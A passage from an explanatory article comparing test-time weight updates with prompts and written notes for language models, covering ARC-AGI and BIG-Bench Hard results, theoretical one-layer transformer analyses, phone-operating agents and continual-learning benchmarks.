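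BIG-Bench Hard is a better test of whether the method works without special transformations. It has 27 varied tasks in ordinary language, such as closing brackets correctly or recommending films. With ten demonstrations per task, prompting scored 50.5% and test-time training scored 57.8%. Training on the ten input-output pairs without demonstrations in the prompt scored only 51.5%, so most of the improvement came from including them during training.

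Some tasks with clear structural rules, including the bracket task, gained 20 to 50 points, but 15 of the 27 tasks gained less than 2 points or got worse. Accuracy at evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that weight updates help with patterns more than with step-by-step calculation, but they leave the explanation open. Their models had to answer without written reasoning, so the experiment doesn't compare weight updates with written reasoning.

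### ARC in late 2026

ARC has become harder since then, but scores have still risen sharply. For ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, reported that the best competition entry that year scored 24% and the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in the results of December 4, 2026, the best entry scored 91.25% and three others passed 85%.

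Faisal attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and "test-time adaptation", which could mean weight updates, notes or both. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) is more specific about one top-ranked system, whose agents write programs for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, test them, and revise the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games that have no stated rules or goal. Frieder's agents scored 75.56% on it without training any weights on the test games. They try a few actions at a time and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts.

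Commercial models have also improved on ARC-AGI-3 through better use of context, so some of their failures to learn from experience came from software that discarded that experience. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense old context. With these settings, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with software that let it carry its own notes forward. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the same model scored 99.9% in another set-up.

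Training at test time is still used in small, cheap systems. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch on the puzzles' demonstrations in an hour and a half. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

This history doesn't prove that the prompt can now do everything weight updates did in 2024. The newer models are much stronger before they see a puzzle, and one of Frieder's selected entries for each test used weights from earlier reinforcement learning. Some of the learning may have moved from test time to earlier training.

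### What one gradient step can correct

Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, calculated the benefit of an update in a transformer with one layer of linear attention. Each task is a weight vector w with d dimensions. The prompt holds n demonstrations, and the model takes one gradient step on k further labelled examples. If the step size is optimal, the error falls by about

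$$\frac{k}{k+d}\cdot\frac{A^2}{A+B}$$

where A + B is the error before the step. A measures how badly the pretrained weights suit this task. B comes from chance variation in the demonstrations, which the model passes on to its predictions. If A is zero, the step achieves nothing, and for a given B, a worse mismatch leaves more to gain.

The update adds a matrix of rank one to the model's weights, which in effect stores an estimate of w. That is enough to learn one task, but it cannot repair everything else in the pretrained weights. With plenty of extra examples, it can therefore be better to start from zero weights. In a case with 400 dimensions and 200 noiseless demonstrations, where the task comes from the training distribution, the paper's formulas give these errors (always predicting zero scores 1):

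| Extra examples | One step from pretrained weights | One step from zero weights | Extra examples in the prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The last column is for a model pretrained on prompts of the longer length. That model does best in every row with extra examples, so without a shift, extra examples are better used in the prompt than for weight updates.

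The result reverses if w points in a direction that never affected the outputs in pretraining. Kwon and colleagues showed that such a model ignores these directions, so its error stays at 1 or above however long the prompt is. One step from zero weights still reduces the error to 0.12 with 4,000 examples, because the step doesn't depend on the pretraining tasks. Starting a real language model from zero would discard everything it learned in pretraining, so the comparison is most useful for small, specialised models.

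Gozeten and colleagues also tried test-time training on TabPFN, a transformer that classifies rows of a table from labelled rows in its prompt. After training, it did almost as well with 200 rows in the prompt as the original model did with 1,000. The paper describes this as needing five times fewer samples, but the training used 1,000 rows. This saves computation rather than data, because each later query needs a shorter prompt.

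### Learning the shape of a function

The second theoretical result covers nonlinear rules. *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (Kuwataka and Suzuki, 2025) studies tasks of the form y = σ(w·x) plus noise, where both the direction w and the polynomial σ change from task to task. For example, σ might square w·x in one task and cube it in another.

The method splits the demonstrations into four groups for different stages of training. A rank-one update to the attention weights first finds w, and the model then refits its next layer to learn the curve. The final predictor no longer takes the demonstrations as input. Its error above the noise has two parts. One shrinks as the network gets wider, and the other shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations roughly halve it.

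In the comparable model without updates, attention produces a useful power of w·x mixed with unwanted higher powers, which leave an error that adding demonstrations can't eliminate. The argument covers only one layer of a particular design, so deep transformers may not have the same limit. Kuwataka and Suzuki add that keeping the demonstrations in the final prompt is more efficient when there are few of them, which fits the success of Akyürek and colleagues' combined method.

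### Combining notes with weight updates

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested the combination on agents that operate phones in *CoAdapt-GUI*. An agent practised in an app that was absent from its training, receiving a reward when it completed a task but seeing no human demonstrations. The system used the agent's successes and failures to revise written notes on procedures, common mistakes and ways to check that a task was complete. It also trained a LoRA adapter by reinforcement learning. It froze both the notes and the adapter before the test.

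Two experiments used different base models. The first tested the model on types of task it had practised, but with new details, such as another contact or date. In the second, the types of task were also new.

| Method | New details, 48 tests | New types of task, 105 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.1% | 38.6% |
| Fixed notes from other apps | 28.8% | 43.3% |
| Weight updates only | 37.5% | 40.0% |
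| Updated notes only | 35.0% | 48.1% |
| Both updated | 45.0% | 52.9% |

The combination did best both times, but the first experiment is small. The combination's lead there of 7.5 points over weight updates alone amounts to fewer than four tests, and the score for weight updates alone comes from an earlier paper.

In the second experiment, updating only the weights added just 1.4 points to the base model when the types of task were new. The agent did worse than it did with fixed notes and no updates, even though it still had those notes. In apps from categories not covered in training, the updates lowered success from 29.4% to 25.5%, a difference of about two tests. The adapter had apparently learned the practised tasks better than the app.

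Notes may also make the weight updates more effective. This kind of reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when all of them fail. In the Chrome browser, every attempt failed for 11 rounds. In round 12, a revised set of notes led to the first successes, which the training could then reinforce.

### Four kinds of change

An agent in long-term use must also keep what it has learned. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) compared eight ways of adapting Qwen3-8B as its tasks or the facts changed. Two rewrite text, with GEPA revising the system prompt and ACE maintaining a set of notes. Four, including ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with GRPO, and SDFT, change all the weights. SDFT fine-tunes the model while holding it close to its previous version. The other two methods store the context in compressed form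 or make temporary weight updates.

| What changed | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
| The subject, from using tools to finance to biology | SDFT ended at or above its starting score on all three | GEPA improved greatly on finance, then lost almost all of it during biology |
| Facts in Wikipedia | GRPO learned some new facts without losing old ones | GEPA learned the most new facts but lost old ones; SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
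| The link between company reports and share prices | SDFT reached about 62% on future years | GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on future years |
| An email account, through the agent's own actions | Notes and fine-tuning both helped | Every method did worse on longer chains of steps |

No method did well in every case. SDFT keeps the model close to its previous version, which protected the model's skills when the subject changed but was a handicap when the facts changed. GRPO had the opposite problem with share prices, where a wrong prediction can earn a reward by luck.

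Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompt-based methods are insufficient in most of these situations. The experiments support this for one small model with its reasoning mode turned off. They also require the methods to carry a single prompt from one subject to the next, but a developer could save the finance prompt and reload it. The email experiment isn't a direct comparison of notes and weight updates, because the notes went to a larger model and the fine-tuning used recordings of a stronger agent.

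The temporary updates are the closest of the eight to test-time training as Akyürek and colleagues used it. Their scores stayed near the untrained model's. Discarding the adapter after every input resets the weights, which prevents forgetting but also stops the model from accumulating what it learns.

### Could notes replace weight updates?

Researchers disagree about whether long contexts and good notes can replace weight updates. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats both approaches as ways to carry a capability that develops over time, but they have different drawbacks and perhaps different limits.

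The case for notes is that text can hold what a worker learns on the job, such as a client's preferences, the layout of a codebase, and which shortcuts failed last month. People can read and correct the notes and pass them on to the next model, whereas an adapter only works with the weights it was trained with. Developers also release better models every few months, so notes would only have to cover the time between releases.

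Updating also takes a lot of compute and carries risks. Guo and colleagues needed 9 to 10 hours on a high-end GPU for each app. A day's work may provide too few examples for gradient descent, which can then overfit to incidental details, as when Skianis and Likas's small update failed once the prompt's wording changed. Lasting updates can also damage other knowledge, as SDFT did with facts that hadn't changed.

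Defenders of weight updates reply that notes store information, but a model needs the right concepts to use it. No prompt, however long, could give a language model from 2019 the abilities of one from 2026. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became an expert by changing its weights over millions of games against itself, and nobody could have written that skill down for the untrained network. A new science would be similar, because each idea builds on others that the model has never learned to use. The theoretical argument that some tasks have no effective prompt supports the same conclusion. On this view, relying on the next release still means relying on weight updates, made by the developer.

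Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many new concepts a job requires between releases. Customer support may require almost none, while years of original research could require a great many. None of the tests above lasts long enough to show what notes can do in research of that length.

Keeping the full history works better in shorter tests. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* gives agents sequences of related tasks, such as fixing a series of bugs in one codebase or playing poker against an opponent with a fixed weakness. With GPT-5.4, leaving the history in the prompt scored 0.189, compared with 0.148 for a memory system called Mem0, 0.104 for a notepad, and 0.066 for ACE. Each did better than the same system with its memory erased between tasks. Summaries evidently lost useful details, which weakens the case for using notes once a history outgrows the context window. None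 of the ranked systems updates its weights, so the results don't show whether training on the same history would have done better.
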